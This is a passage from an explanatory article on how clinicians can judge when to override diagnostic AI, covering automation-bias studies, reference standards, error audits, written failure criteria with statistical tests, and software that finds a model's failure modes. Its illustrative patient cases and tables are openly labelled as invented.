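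In the first part, software offered some participants ten possible labels for each term they marked. On difficult terms, for which none of the ten was right, these participants evidently noticed a problem, because they searched beyond the list more than 80% of the time. Yet they marked and correctly labelled only about half of the difficult terms, roughly the same share as participants who had no suggestions.

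For one group, the researchers also deleted the right label from the list for some terms that the software normally handled well. Participants then searched less often (73% of the time) and got 53% of these terms right, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some accepted a similar but wrong label, such as "ultrasonography" when the note meant an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. When a model is usually right about a kind of case, people can therefore find its omissions harder to correct, especially if the list contains something close to the right answer.

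In the second part, the software filled in many of the marks and labels beforehand. When it had marked a real term but given it the wrong label, the typical participant left only 17% of the errors uncorrected. Participants were worse at adding what the software had left out. They found 58% of the less obvious terms it had skipped, while those who worked without pre-filled marks found 74%.

Only three people worked without pre-filled marks, so that comparison is weak. The participants' own earlier results are better evidence. Among the people given pre-filled marks, only one found a larger share of such terms than in the first part, and on average the share fell by 12%. All of them still said the marks had made the remaining terms easier to find.

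A doctor reading a differential list faces a problem similar to that of someone labelling notes for a study, although labelling isn't diagnosis and a mistake in the study harmed nobody. The doctor can examine and reject every condition on the list without asking which one is missing, and may believe she has been thorough.

### How anyone establishes the right answer

A doctor who corrects the model may also be wrong, so the correction has to be checked against a reference standard. A biopsy is often the best available because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the scan, although the needle can miss a tumour and a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. The bigger problem is that doctors biopsy only what they or the model flagged as suspicious, so biopsies can expose false alarms but seldom reveal disease that everyone missed.

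Follow-up can reveal those missed diseases, but slowly. A breast radiologist interviewed for *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) said it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong. By then, a tumour may have appeared that wasn't there at the time of the scan. Some patients never come back, so their outcomes stay unknown.

An expert panel can judge any case with an adequate record, but its members may share the same mistaken beliefs. Their final verdict can also hide substantial disagreement. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, at least four physicians reviewed each patient's record and rated each disease from 1 (likely) to 4 (unlikely), with an average of 2.5 as the cutoff. Ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 3 average 2.25, so the patient would count as having the disease even though two of the four physicians leaned against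 it. Panels can also favour one side if they know whose answer they are judging. Sensible Medicine criticises the urgent-care study because the physicians who judged the answers were not blinded.

Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers evaluated five AI tools. The developers of the two breast-imaging tools had used biopsy results as the correct answers. For one of these tools, if there was no biopsy, they used a physician's diagnosis after a year. For the other three tools, which estimated bone age, sorted chest X-rays and outlined brain tumours, the developers had treated radiologists' opinions as the correct answers. All five tools had impressive published results but disappointed the managers in the hospital's own trials.

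When a tool's result differed from a radiologist's opinion in the trials, the managers could not tell which was wrong, because the hospital also relied mainly on its own radiologists' opinions, even for the breast tools. One manager questioned this usual standard, asking "is the radiologist right?", and said that nobody knew. The managers also discovered that the radiologists who labelled cases for the mammogram tool had not looked at the patients' earlier scans, which radiologists always do in practice.

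A hospital that uses its clinicians' readings as the reference standard will count every override as correct by definition. To learn anything from their disagreements with a model, it needs independent evidence, such as a biopsy, or at least a reader who doesn't know which answer came from the model.

### How often an override is right

When a doctor and a model give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the doctor is right with probability *d* and the model with probability *m*, and that their errors are unrelated. The doctor is then right in this share of their disagreements:

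*d*(1 − *m*) / (*d*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *d*))

A doctor who is right 85% of the time, working with a model that is right 88% of the time, will be right in 44% of their disagreements. If she always overrules the model, she does slightly more harm than good. In a group of patients for whom the model is right only 40% of the time, she will be right in 89% of disagreements. This assumes that she is still right 85% of the time in that group, but a group that is hard for the model may be hard for her too.

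*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial program that does poorly for children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. These children's bones can look unusual after repeated breaks, and the program's maker had not trained it specifically for such patients. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read 336 X-ray images from 48 children, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with the program's output.

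Working alone, the average radiologist judged 83.4% of examinations correctly, compared with 74.8% for the program. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the program about a fracture, and they were right in 76 of them (88%). The program missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24. In one image, it marked a normal growth plate at the top of a 12-year-old's thigh bone, where none of the radiologists marked a fracture. In seven of the ten instances where the program was right, most of the radiologists reported a fracture that didn't exist.

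The 88% applies to the majority opinion of several readers. A single clinician has no other readers to outvote her mistakes, so her overrides will be less reliable. For individual fractures, the average radiologist was 76.3% accurate and the program 65.2%. If their errors were unrelated, one radiologist would be right in about 63% of disagreements, according to the formula. The reference standard may also have favoured the radiologists because two other radiologists set it by agreement, although those two could consult earlier X-rays and the reason for the scan.

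The second round gives some indication of when individual radiologists should defer to the program. When they could see its output, they changed their verdict on an average of 50 images each. About 37 of those changes brought them into agreement with the program, and 83% of these were improvements. Of the roughly 13 changes that went against the program, only 47% were improvements. Even a program less accurate than its users can therefore help them, in this case mainly by leading them to withdraw false alarms.

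It also led them to remove their marks from some real fractures. When radiologists removed a mark where the program had none, 46% of the removals were mistakes. The average number of missed fractures rose from 41 to 47 out of 206. As in the experiment with hidden predictions, clinicians seem to have become less willing to report something the software hadn't flagged. However, everyone first read the images without the program, so Pauling and colleagues can't rule out that some of the changes came from practice.

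### The case against overriding

In the August 2026 *JAMA* commentary *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla argue that doctors who check AI will soon do more harm than good. They claim that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including differential diagnosis. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they argue, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who depend on it lose their skills.

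Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two reviews cited in a commentary. One combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, and found that when AI was better than people at a task, people working with AI did worse than AI alone. The other covered 52 clinical studies and found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The commentary attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

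The formula for disagreements leads to the same conclusion. If a model is right 95% of the time and a doctor 80%, the doctor will be right in only 17% of their disagreements. If she always sided with herself, she would overrule nearly five correct answers for each error she fixed.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and Neal Khosla is Curai Health's chief executive. That is a reason to read the evidence carefully, but it doesn't refute it. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that he doubts "simply performing a diagnostic test" amounts to practising medicine. He may be right, but that doesn't refute the evidence either, because patients need a correct diagnosis whether or not making it counts as practising medicine.

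A better reply, drawn from the commentary's own evidence, is that a model can be better than doctors on average and still be worse in some recognisable group of patients. In that group, a doctor's correction could help even if she ought to accept the model's answer everywhere else. The review of 106 experiments also found that working together improved the results when people were better than the AI. The commentary acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features.

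### Comparing errors on the same cases

To find such groups, a hospital has to know how clinicians and the model perform on the same patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit. Clinicians first record their diagnosis without seeing the model's. The hospital then runs the model on the same information and compares both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance. The paper includes an invented example with 1,000 cases.

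| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The model made 75 errors and the clinicians made 95, so a hospital that had to choose one would choose the model. But the clinicians were right in 60 of the 75 cases the model got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would make only 15 errors.

Nobody can choose that well, but knowing one of the model's failure modes could achieve part of the gain. Suppose 40 of the 60 errors made only by the model occur in patients with one recognisable set of symptoms, along with 10 of the 80 made only by the clinicians. A hospital that follows its clinicians for those patients and the model for everyone else would make 75 − 40 + 10 = 45 errors, fewer than either alone. If the clinicians made 40 of their 80 errors in those patients instead of 10, following them there would gain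 nothing, however well they knew the model's weakness.

In the 15 cases where the clinician and the model are both wrong, neither can correct the other. That is about twice as many as the seven expected if their errors were unrelated (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). Amoei and colleagues think this kind of overlap is plausible, and cite evidence that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. They recommend that when the clinician and the model disagree, a second clinician judge the case independently. This would not catch cases where the clinician and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis, because only a disagreement prompts a second opinion.

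The audit works only if the clinicians answer first and the model doesn't see their answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. An audit of separate answers can't show what clinicians will do once they see the model's output, so the researchers want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

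The proposal is untested, and the researchers behind it know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own cases. It could also require a great many cases. For example, they suggest rejecting a model if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as chance would produce. At the error rates in their example, an audit of 1,000 cases would clear a model whose errors were completely unrelated to the clinicians' errors only 3% of the time, because the estimate would usually be too uncertain. An audit of 20,000 cases would clear it 60% of the time, but few hospitals could check that many diagnoses against a good reference standard.

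Checking whether doctors do better than the model in one suspected failure mode may take fewer cases. If the symptom set occurs in 4% of patients, an audit of 1,000 patients would include about 40 who have it, enough to reveal a large difference. The same audit would include only about two patients with a symptom set that occurs in 0.2%.

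## Turning unwritten knowledge into a written criterion

A hospital can check a suspected failure mode only after someone has described it. Dr Lind's first description might be "it always says stomach with these patients". A colleague wouldn't know which patients she meant, what the model had missed or how often. He needs a written criterion, a rule that gives the symptom set, the model's usual error with those symptoms, the correction to consider and the evidence for both.

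### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses in practice without having put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi added that a witness who can't describe a face can often rebuild it from police pictures of noses and mouths, so how much people can tell depends partly on how they are asked.

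In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished knowledge that people haven't put into words from knowledge that they can't put into words. An experienced technician may never mention a step because it seems obvious to her or because nobody has asked. A cyclist can't turn her sense of balance into instructions, even when asked.

"It always says stomach with these patients" contains some of both. The hospital stores the model's lists, so anyone can check "always" by counting how often the same three diagnoses appear. "These patients" is harder to define. If Dr Lind recognises them by their age, diabetes and symptoms, she just hasn't listed those features, and good questions should bring them out. But if she recognises them by a greyness in the face, she may not be able to describe it well enough for a colleague to see it too.

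When a language model works only from notes, anything in them that misleads it is already in words. But it may also be wrong because the notes leave something out, such as the grey face, and in that case Dr Lind is reacting to information the model never received. With an image classifier, a radiologist may recognise a texture she can't name, but she could still collect examples for her colleagues to look at.

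Some of this knowledge is published in a single sentence. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of software that looks for bleeding in the brain after an injury, reports from experience that the software does worse in neurosurgical patients with implants such as shunts and pressure probes, mainly because metal distorts the scan. This description is useful because any radiologist can see an implant. But the sentence gives no count, so a reader can't tell whether the software fails in a tenth of these patients or in half.

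### Asking about one case at a time

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out how skilled people make decisions. One of them, the critical decision method, is an interview about a real incident. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s after studying fire commanders, and Robert Hoffman and Beth Crandall later helped refine it.

The interviewer takes the expert through the same incident several times. The expert first tells the story without interruption. They then draw up a timeline and mark each point where she made a decision or changed her mind. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what else she considered. Finally, the interviewer changes the facts and asks whether she would have decided differently.

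Suppose Dr Lind tells an interviewer about a 78-year-old woman for whom she distrusted the model's list of diagnoses. When asked what she noticed, she mentions the three stomach complaints and the patient's damp gown. The interviewer then asks how she would have judged the list if details of the case had been different. She says she wouldn't have doubted it for a woman of 40, and she isn't sure about a patient without diabetes. If the woman had complained of chest pain, she says, the model would have put a heart attack on the list. Dr Lind had never thought of the absence of chest pain as part of the pattern, and she might not have mentioned it if the interviewer had only asked her to describe these patients.

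Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used such interviews in a 1993 study of nurses who could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before the test results came back. They compiled a list of signs from the nurses' accounts of particular babies, and some of those signs were missing from the medical literature of the time.

Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 80 studies that had used cognitive task analysis to understand clinicians' decisions, 36 of them with the critical decision method. They list aims such as training, reducing errors and deciding whether a support tool was needed, but not finding out how an existing diagnostic program errs. Using the method this way is a reasonable extension, but the review contains no evidence that it works.

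An interviewer who wants to learn about a model would have to adapt the method, because a doctor asked for a striking case will probably remember a failure. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* used a "routine" version, which keeps the interview on a recent, ordinary case. For Dr Lind, that might be the last older patient with diabetes and nausea who really did have gastroenteritis. If she doubted the model's list for that patient too, the interviewer would learn that her description of when the model is wrong is too broad.

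The interviewer also needs to separate what clinicians know about the model from what they know about the cases. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* used interviews to compare how specialists in congenital heart disease and emergency physicians think about the same kind of patient. A hospital could likewise interview long-standing users of a model and equally experienced clinicians who are new to it. If only the long-standing users say that the model leaves heart attacks off its list of diagnoses for these patients, they may have learned this from using the model.

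According to Swaby and colleagues, experts describing a task may omit up to 70% of its components and decision steps. That figure comes from research on teaching an emergency operation to open the airway, so it may differ for diagnosis. Interviewing several users may fill some of the gaps, if they don't all omit the same things. But even many interviews can't show how often the model is wrong, because people don't remember a fair sample of its lists.

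### Writing down each disagreement

A record made at the time depends less on memory. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane advises trainees to write one line every time they overrule the model or it overrules them. He argues that after a year they will know where the model fails in their own department and patients, which they can't learn from any published study. He offers no data from anyone who has done this.

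A useful line for the emergency department would contain the date, the patient's symptoms on arrival, the model's list, the doctor's own diagnosis, and a space to add the final diagnosis later. Because the doctor writes the symptoms down before she knows the outcome, she can't unconsciously adjust them to fit.

Because the record contains only disagreements, it can misstate the error rate. Suppose Dr Lind objects to 25 of the 40 lists for the older patients, and 20 of those 25 are wrong. Her record will show an error rate of 80%. It omits the 15 lists she accepted, four of which are also wrong, so the true rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

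Those four matter most because nobody caught them. Pesapane describes an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers whose median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's result was falsely reassuring. They looked less often, and for less time, at the images that contained cancer. A reader who accepts the reassurance has no disagreement to write down, so the record will have the fewest entries for the errors that mislead readers most.

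Recording every disagreement can also fill the record with trivial entries. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the program's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans. In 206 of those 546, the differences did not affect what should happen to the patient. It would be more practical to record only disagreements that would change a test, a treatment or a follow-up appointment.

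The record also can't show who was wrong. A chest radiologist who reviewed the 546 scans sided with the original report in all but two. But *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes 11 cases in which a program marked a rib fracture that the radiologist's report didn't mention, and CT scans showed that seven of the fractures were real. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't give an error rate, but a radiologist who had recorded all 11 as the program's mistakes would have been wrong about seven of them.

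A record of disagreements between a program and radiology reports needs follow-up as well as a second opinion, because even expert review may not settle which was right. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at five English hospital trusts in which the two disagreed on 28,261 of 93,326 chest X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements and judged that the program had wrongly reported a lung nodule on 5,783 X-rays. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer after 150 of these, or 2.6%, compared with 0.7% of the reviewed X-rays on which neither the program nor the experts saw a nodule. The program wasn't necessarily right all 150 times, since a cancer may have appeared later or in another part of the lung, but the difference suggests that some of its supposed false alarms were real findings.

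### Reviewing errors as a collection

Once a department has collected confirmed errors, several people can look through them for common features. Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025) published such a collection in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*. They ran a commercial program on old chest X-rays, some from patients who developed lung cancer up to six years later and some from patients who did not. A consultant radiologist who had not written the original reports then re-examined the discrepancies.

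The radiologist traced many false alarms to normal anatomy. The program had mistaken nipples, shoulder blades, blood vessels seen end-on and companion shadows (faint lines of soft tissue along a bone) for nodules. It had also misread a breast shadow as an infection with a possible nodule, and reported fluid around the lungs in an underexposed image. In the cases shown, heart-monitor leads and the wires that close the breastbone after surgery did not cause errors. Knowing this stops users from inventing unnecessary warnings.

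Some of these descriptions also suggest what to do. Radiographers are supposed to position the patient so that the shoulder blades lie outside the lungs on the image. If a shoulder blade has caused the mark, a correctly positioned X-ray may remove the problem without anyone having to learn to distrust the program.

The review is less useful for deciding how much to distrust the program. One radiologist made the judgments, and the published account omits both the number of false alarms due to each cause and the number of nipple shadows the program correctly ignored. If the program ignored 99 in every 100, a visible nipple would be a poor reason to doubt it, even if many of the errors reviewed involved nipples.

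The program seems to have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the original report. For example, it marked the upper right lung of a 62-year-old woman whose X-ray the radiologist had reported as normal. More than five years later, a scan showed a tumour there. A disagreement record made at the time of the X-ray would probably have listed this as another false alarm.

Counting the causes of errors is more useful than collecting pictures of them, but it doesn't show how often the program is right when the same causes are present. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* examines all 14 false alarms from a program that looks for fractures in the neck. Six involved wear or thinning of the bones, three involved old fractures, and three involved distortions in the image. A radiologist might conclude that worn bones cause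 false alarms, but worn bones are common in older patients, and the program may have read many such scans correctly. The program also missed 15 fractures. Ten of its 29 errors were on scans that the first two radiologists had disagreed about, so some of these cases were hard for radiologists too.

Having several reviewers helps identify apparent errors that aren't real. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes software that searches medical records for harm to patients. In 28 of 300 records, the apparent error was due to disagreement between the human reviewers. The software failed to extract the necessary information from 22 records and got a drug dose wrong in six. A single reviewer would never have discovered the disagreements, which were the largest category. Reviewers should write down their explanations before discussing them, or they may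 all adopt the most senior person's theory.

Reviews can also stop at describing the output. For *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist examined 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports and found that one of the recurring faults was generic stock sentences. Like Dr Lind's complaint that the model "always says stomach", this finding doesn't identify the patients for whom the stock sentence is wrong.

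In *When AI Gets it Wrong* (2025), Alexandra Hodder, a medical student, proposes that hospitals build libraries of AI misreadings for teaching. Hodder also describes a session in which trainees look at scans that the hospital's software has flagged for bleeding and explain whether they agree. The session would be better evidence of when the software is likely to be wrong, because the flagged scans include its correct answers as well as its errors. Trainees who saw only errors could easily learn to distrust the software on a kind of case it usually handles well.

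### The medical algorithmic audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) combined error review with counting, which error reviews usually lack. They adapted a five-step procedure that other researchers had designed for organisations auditing their own AI. The table applies this procedure to the invented emergency department.

| Step | What the auditors do | In the emergency department |
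|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the model is for and which outcomes are unacceptable | It suggests diagnoses to doctors, and a patient with a heart attack must not go home untreated |
| Mapping | Trace how the model fits into care, and rank what could go wrong | Find out whether doctors see the list before or after the ECG |
| Collecting materials | Gather outputs, patient data and earlier evaluations | Retrieve the 1,000 lists, the notes and the final diagnoses |
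| Testing | Look for common features among the errors, measure error rates in subgroups and try altered inputs | Read the 120 wrong lists, then find every patient who resembles those in a suspected pattern |
| Reflection | Decide whether to continue, restrict or stop using the model | Require heart tests for patients who fit the pattern |

Auditors rank the risks by scoring each one for severity and frequency, and sometimes for how easily staff would detect it. In Liu and colleagues' example, the severity scale ran from 1 (minor) to 4 (possible injury or death). Auditors can use the scores to decide which problem to examine first, but not to judge whether the model is safe. Unlike coverage and error ratio, the scores take harm into account.

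Hospital staff can do most of this without the model's code, as long as they can run new cases through the model. For example, they could take the notes of the 24 older patients with wrong lists, add "chest pain" to each and run the model again. If a heart attack appeared on most of the new lists, that would give some support to Dr Lind's answer in the interview.

The example audit concerned a program that detects hip fractures. When a radiologist looked through the program's errors, hips with abnormal bones seemed to turn up too often. Some belonged to patients with Paget's disease, which disrupts the way bone renews itself. The auditors then labelled every hip with abnormal bones in the test set, including those the program had read correctly. The program's error rate was 50% for these hips and 2.5% overall.

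The test set of 400 contained only six such hips, so the 50% means three errors. Liu and colleagues warn that subgroup results like this can only suggest a pattern, which auditors should confirm in a large enough sample. If the pattern were confirmed, the hospital could stop using the program for patients with deformed hips. Liu and colleagues also caution that handling some patients differently may leave them with worse care.

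### Hospitals that have tried it

Few hospital trials of the audit have been published. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) is a protocol for one, on a skin cancer program at University Hospitals Birmingham, and contains no results. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that most of their AI projects weren't yet fully in use. The most common check was to manually compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports, which is a disagreement record with the radiologist as the standard. According to *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, no formal rule sets how often a hospital should audit, and guidance on who should take part is inconsistent.

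*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic's radiology department monitors 17 programs it developed itself, and calls part of this work an ongoing medical algorithm audit. One program outlines the arteries of the neck and brain so that specialists can build three-dimensional images. It often crashed without producing anything, so the specialists had to outline the arteries themselves, and the typical job took 44 minutes instead of 19.

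The specialists reported the crashes one at a time, and each case looked unique to the people investigating. The team saw a pattern only when they put all the cases together for the program's annual review in 2024. Most of the crashes involved scans from a new type of CT scanner, but the scanner type was too broad an explanation, because many scans from the new machines went through without trouble. The team then compared failed scans with successful ones and found that large images and thin slices, which the new scanners often produced, caused the crashes.

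The team then wrote a rule against sending the program images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. The rule has most of what a written criterion needs, because staff can recognise the cases beforehand and know what will go wrong and what to do instead. Successful cases matter too, since without them the Mayo team might have excluded the new scanners altogether.

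A crash is much easier to study than a wrong diagnosis, though, because everyone can see that the program has produced nothing. The team didn't need biopsies, follow-up or expert panels to identify one. Cook and colleagues report that the rule reduced the technical burden and avoided delays, but they don't give the failure rates before and after it was introduced.

### Writing the criterion

A criterion for the forty older patients could fit on a card. The version, date and count are as invented as the patients.

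| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Symptom set | Over 70, with diabetes, nausea, sweating and fatigue, and no chest pain |
| Usual output | Gastroenteritis, reflux and viral illness |
| Correction to consider | Add heart attack to the model's list |
| Action | ECG and troponin test before accepting the list; repeat both if the first results are normal |
| Errors and total cases | Right diagnosis missing from 24 of 40 lists; heart attack in 18 of the 24 |
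| Model version | 4.1 |
| Date and author | 1 September 2026, Dr Lind |

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. According to the card, doctors should test for a heart attack, not diagnose one, and keep the rest of the model's list.

The symptom set has to mean the same thing to everyone. Age over 70 is clear, but one nurse may record sweating that another doesn't think worth mentioning. To test this, two doctors could separately apply the description to the same 1,000 sets of notes. If they picked out quite different patients, Dr Lind would need to reword it before anyone counted errors.

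The action should also differ from what the department already does. Many emergency doctors would order an ECG for such a patient whatever the model suggested, so for them the card would add little except the reminder to repeat a normal test. The total of 40 is as important as the 24 errors, because a colleague needs both to work out how often the warning will be unnecessary. He can use the model version and date to check whether the card still applies to the software he is using, and he can contact the named author with questions.

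### Testing the criterion

Suppose Dr Lind had started from memory, with five patients of this kind and three wrong lists. That is the same 60% error rate as 24 in 40, but much weaker evidence. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that fit a count reasonably well. For *n* cases, of which a share *p* are errors, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

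Three errors in five cases give an interval of about 23% to 88% for the error rate, while 24 in 40 give 45% to 74%. The formula assumes that the cases are a fair sample. Five cases that a doctor happens to remember probably aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater than the first interval shows.

A search through many symptom sets creates a further problem. At a 12% error rate, as before, three or more errors in a given set of five cases happen by luck about 1.4% of the time. If the department's doctors between them have noticed 50 symptom sets, each with five cases, the chance that at least one set will contain three or more errors is:

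1 − (1 − 0.0143)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

A model with no failure modes would therefore have about an even chance of producing a convincing but false pattern of errors. If the hospital asked its doctors for the most striking pattern they had seen, they would report that one.

To avoid relying on memory, the hospital has to find every patient who fits the description, including those whose lists were right. Someone who hasn't seen the model's lists or the final diagnoses should select them, because a person who knows that the model got a borderline patient right may decide that he doesn't fit. If this search found 24 errors in 40 cases, luck would no longer be a serious explanation. At a 12% error rate, the chance of so many errors is less than one in a billion, even after allowing for the 50 symptom sets examined.

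The 60% could still be too high. Dr Lind may have settled on "over 70" because the failures she remembered happened to be in patients over 70, and some of those cases are among the 24. A description fitted to one group of patients will usually do less well on the next. She therefore has to finalize the wording and then test it on patients whose cases did not influence it.

The hospital could take the next 20 patients who meet the criterion and decide beforehand to keep it if the model's lists are wrong for at least seven of them. If the model is no worse for these patients than for others, the criterion would pass only about 0.7% of the time. If the model is wrong for 60% of them, it would pass more than 99% of the time. With a true error rate of 40%, the criterion would fail a quarter of the time, even though a 40% error rate that includes missed heart attacks would be worth a warning. A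 narrow failure is therefore a reason to collect more cases before discarding the criterion.

At a rate of 4%, the department would see 20 patients with the symptom set among its next 500. If the rate were only 0.2%, the department would need 10,000 patients to see 20, and several hospitals might have to share the work.

Each of the 20 patients needs a reliable final diagnosis, whether or not a doctor doubted the list. The card helps by requiring an ECG and a troponin test for everyone who fits it. Those tests won't identify other diseases that the model sometimes misses, so the hospital would also have to follow up patients whose heart tests were normal.

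The correction needs a separate check. If 12 of the 20 new lists are wrong, about nine of those 12 patients should turn out to have had a heart attack. If the diagnoses missing from the lists are mostly something else, doctors would still be right to doubt the list, but those who followed the card would look for the wrong disease.

### When experts misjudge their own reasons

We have good reason to doubt experts' explanations of their own judgment. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the qualities of the stockings and never mentioned position. Dr Lind may likewise believe that she responds to the patient's sweating when she is responding to a worried remark from the triage nurse. Even a careful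 interview could then produce a detailed and sincere account of something that never influenced her.

If so, the account is poor evidence of how Dr Lind thinks, but her criterion is a claim about the model. Checking 20 new cases can show whether the model leaves the right diagnosis off most of these patients' lists, however she came to suspect it. How well an expert understands her own thinking doesn't determine whether her rule works.

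Testing Dr Lind's card can show which of its cues don't matter, but it can't supply a cue she never mentioned. If the card fails, she may have been wrong about the model, or right about it but bad at describing the patients.

The hospital can tell these apart by testing Dr Lind along with her card. Before any results come back, she marks the lists she distrusts, and someone else applies the card to the same patients. If the lists she marks are wrong no more often than the rest, her sense of the model was probably mistaken. If she regularly picks out wrong lists that the card misses, she knows something she hasn't yet written down. The next interview should then start with the patients for whom her marks differed from the card's results.

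## Finding failure modes by computer and teaching them to users

Dr Lind's card began with something she had noticed, but software can look for failure modes that nobody has noticed, as long as the hospital has stored the model's outputs and knows the final diagnoses. Researchers have built several such programs and have tried teaching people the patterns one program found. The participants were online workers, doctoral students and friends, not clinicians, so the results can only suggest what would happen in a hospital.

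### Cases as points in space

The software first uses an embedding model to turn each case into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. The embedding model has been trained to give similar vectors to texts or images with similar content. "Diabetic man of 78, nauseous and sweating" and "elderly woman with type 2 diabetes, vomiting, clammy" would probably have vectors close together, although they share hardly any words. The software then groups cases whose vectors are close together and looks for groups in which the diagnostic AI makes many errors. Finally, a language model reads cases from each of these groups and describes what they have in common.

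Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) was an early method for finding a model's failure modes by computer. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced another, IntegrAI. In an earlier study, some of the IntegrAI researchers had asked people to work out for themselves where a model failed and to describe those cases. Only half of the participants described them accurately, and that half performed better afterwards. The researchers therefore decided to automate the descriptions.

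IntegrAI defines a group by a centre *c*, a radius γ and a set of weights *w*. A case with vector *e* belongs to the group if its weighted distance from the centre is less than the radius:

√(Σ *w*ᵢ²(*e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²) < γ

The weights let the software ignore differences that don't matter. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the centre is (0.8, 0.3) and the radius is 0.2. If both weights are 1, a case at (0.7, 0.9) is 0.61 from the centre and falls outside the group. If the second weight is 0.1, the distance is 0.12 and the case falls inside. The vectors also include the model's output, so a group could consist of older patients for whom the model listed stomach complaints.

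IntegrAI adjusts the centre, radius and weights to find the group in which a change of habit would help users most. Suppose doctors accept the model's lists for all forty older patients in the invented emergency department and so miss the right diagnosis in 24 cases. If they would miss only 14 without the model, telling them to ignore the model for these patients would prevent ten errors. If they would miss 30 without it, ignoring the model would do harm, however often it fails. To make this comparison, Mozannar and colleagues had to collect people's answers without the model and record when people relied on it. A hospital would likewise need its doctors' unaided diagnoses, which few hospitals have.

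The software also needs limits on the size of a group. When Stringham and colleagues later tested IntegrAI, they required each group to contain between 3% and 20% of the cases. The forty older patients make up 4% of the department's cases, so they would barely qualify, but a symptom set found in 0.2% of patients would not. A hospital could lower the minimum, but the software would then find more small groups in which the model had failed by chance. The software can examine far more combinations than the department's doctors could, so the hospital has even more reason to test each pattern on new patients.

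Mozannar and colleagues tested whether IntegrAI could find groups they had planted. They simulated people and models with particular strengths and weaknesses, such as a model that did well on daytime images and badly on images of highways. They then compared the software's groups with the planted ones, using a score on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Both IntegrAI and Domino found groups that overlapped only loosely with the planted ones, with IntegrAI scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on three sets of data and Domino between 0.04 and 0.11.

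### Describing a group in words

Doctors can't use a vector to recognise which patients belong to the group, so the group needs a description in words. A language model that reads only cases from inside the group tends to write one that is too broad, because those cases don't show which features also occur outside it. IntegrAI therefore has the language model write a first description by contrasting 15 cases from inside the group with five from outside.

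The software then converts the description into a vector and uses it to find two counterexamples. One is the case outside the group that most resembles the description, which suggests that the description is too broad. The other is the case inside the group that least resembles it, which suggests that the description leaves something out. The software adds both cases to the examples, the language model writes a new description, and the process repeats.

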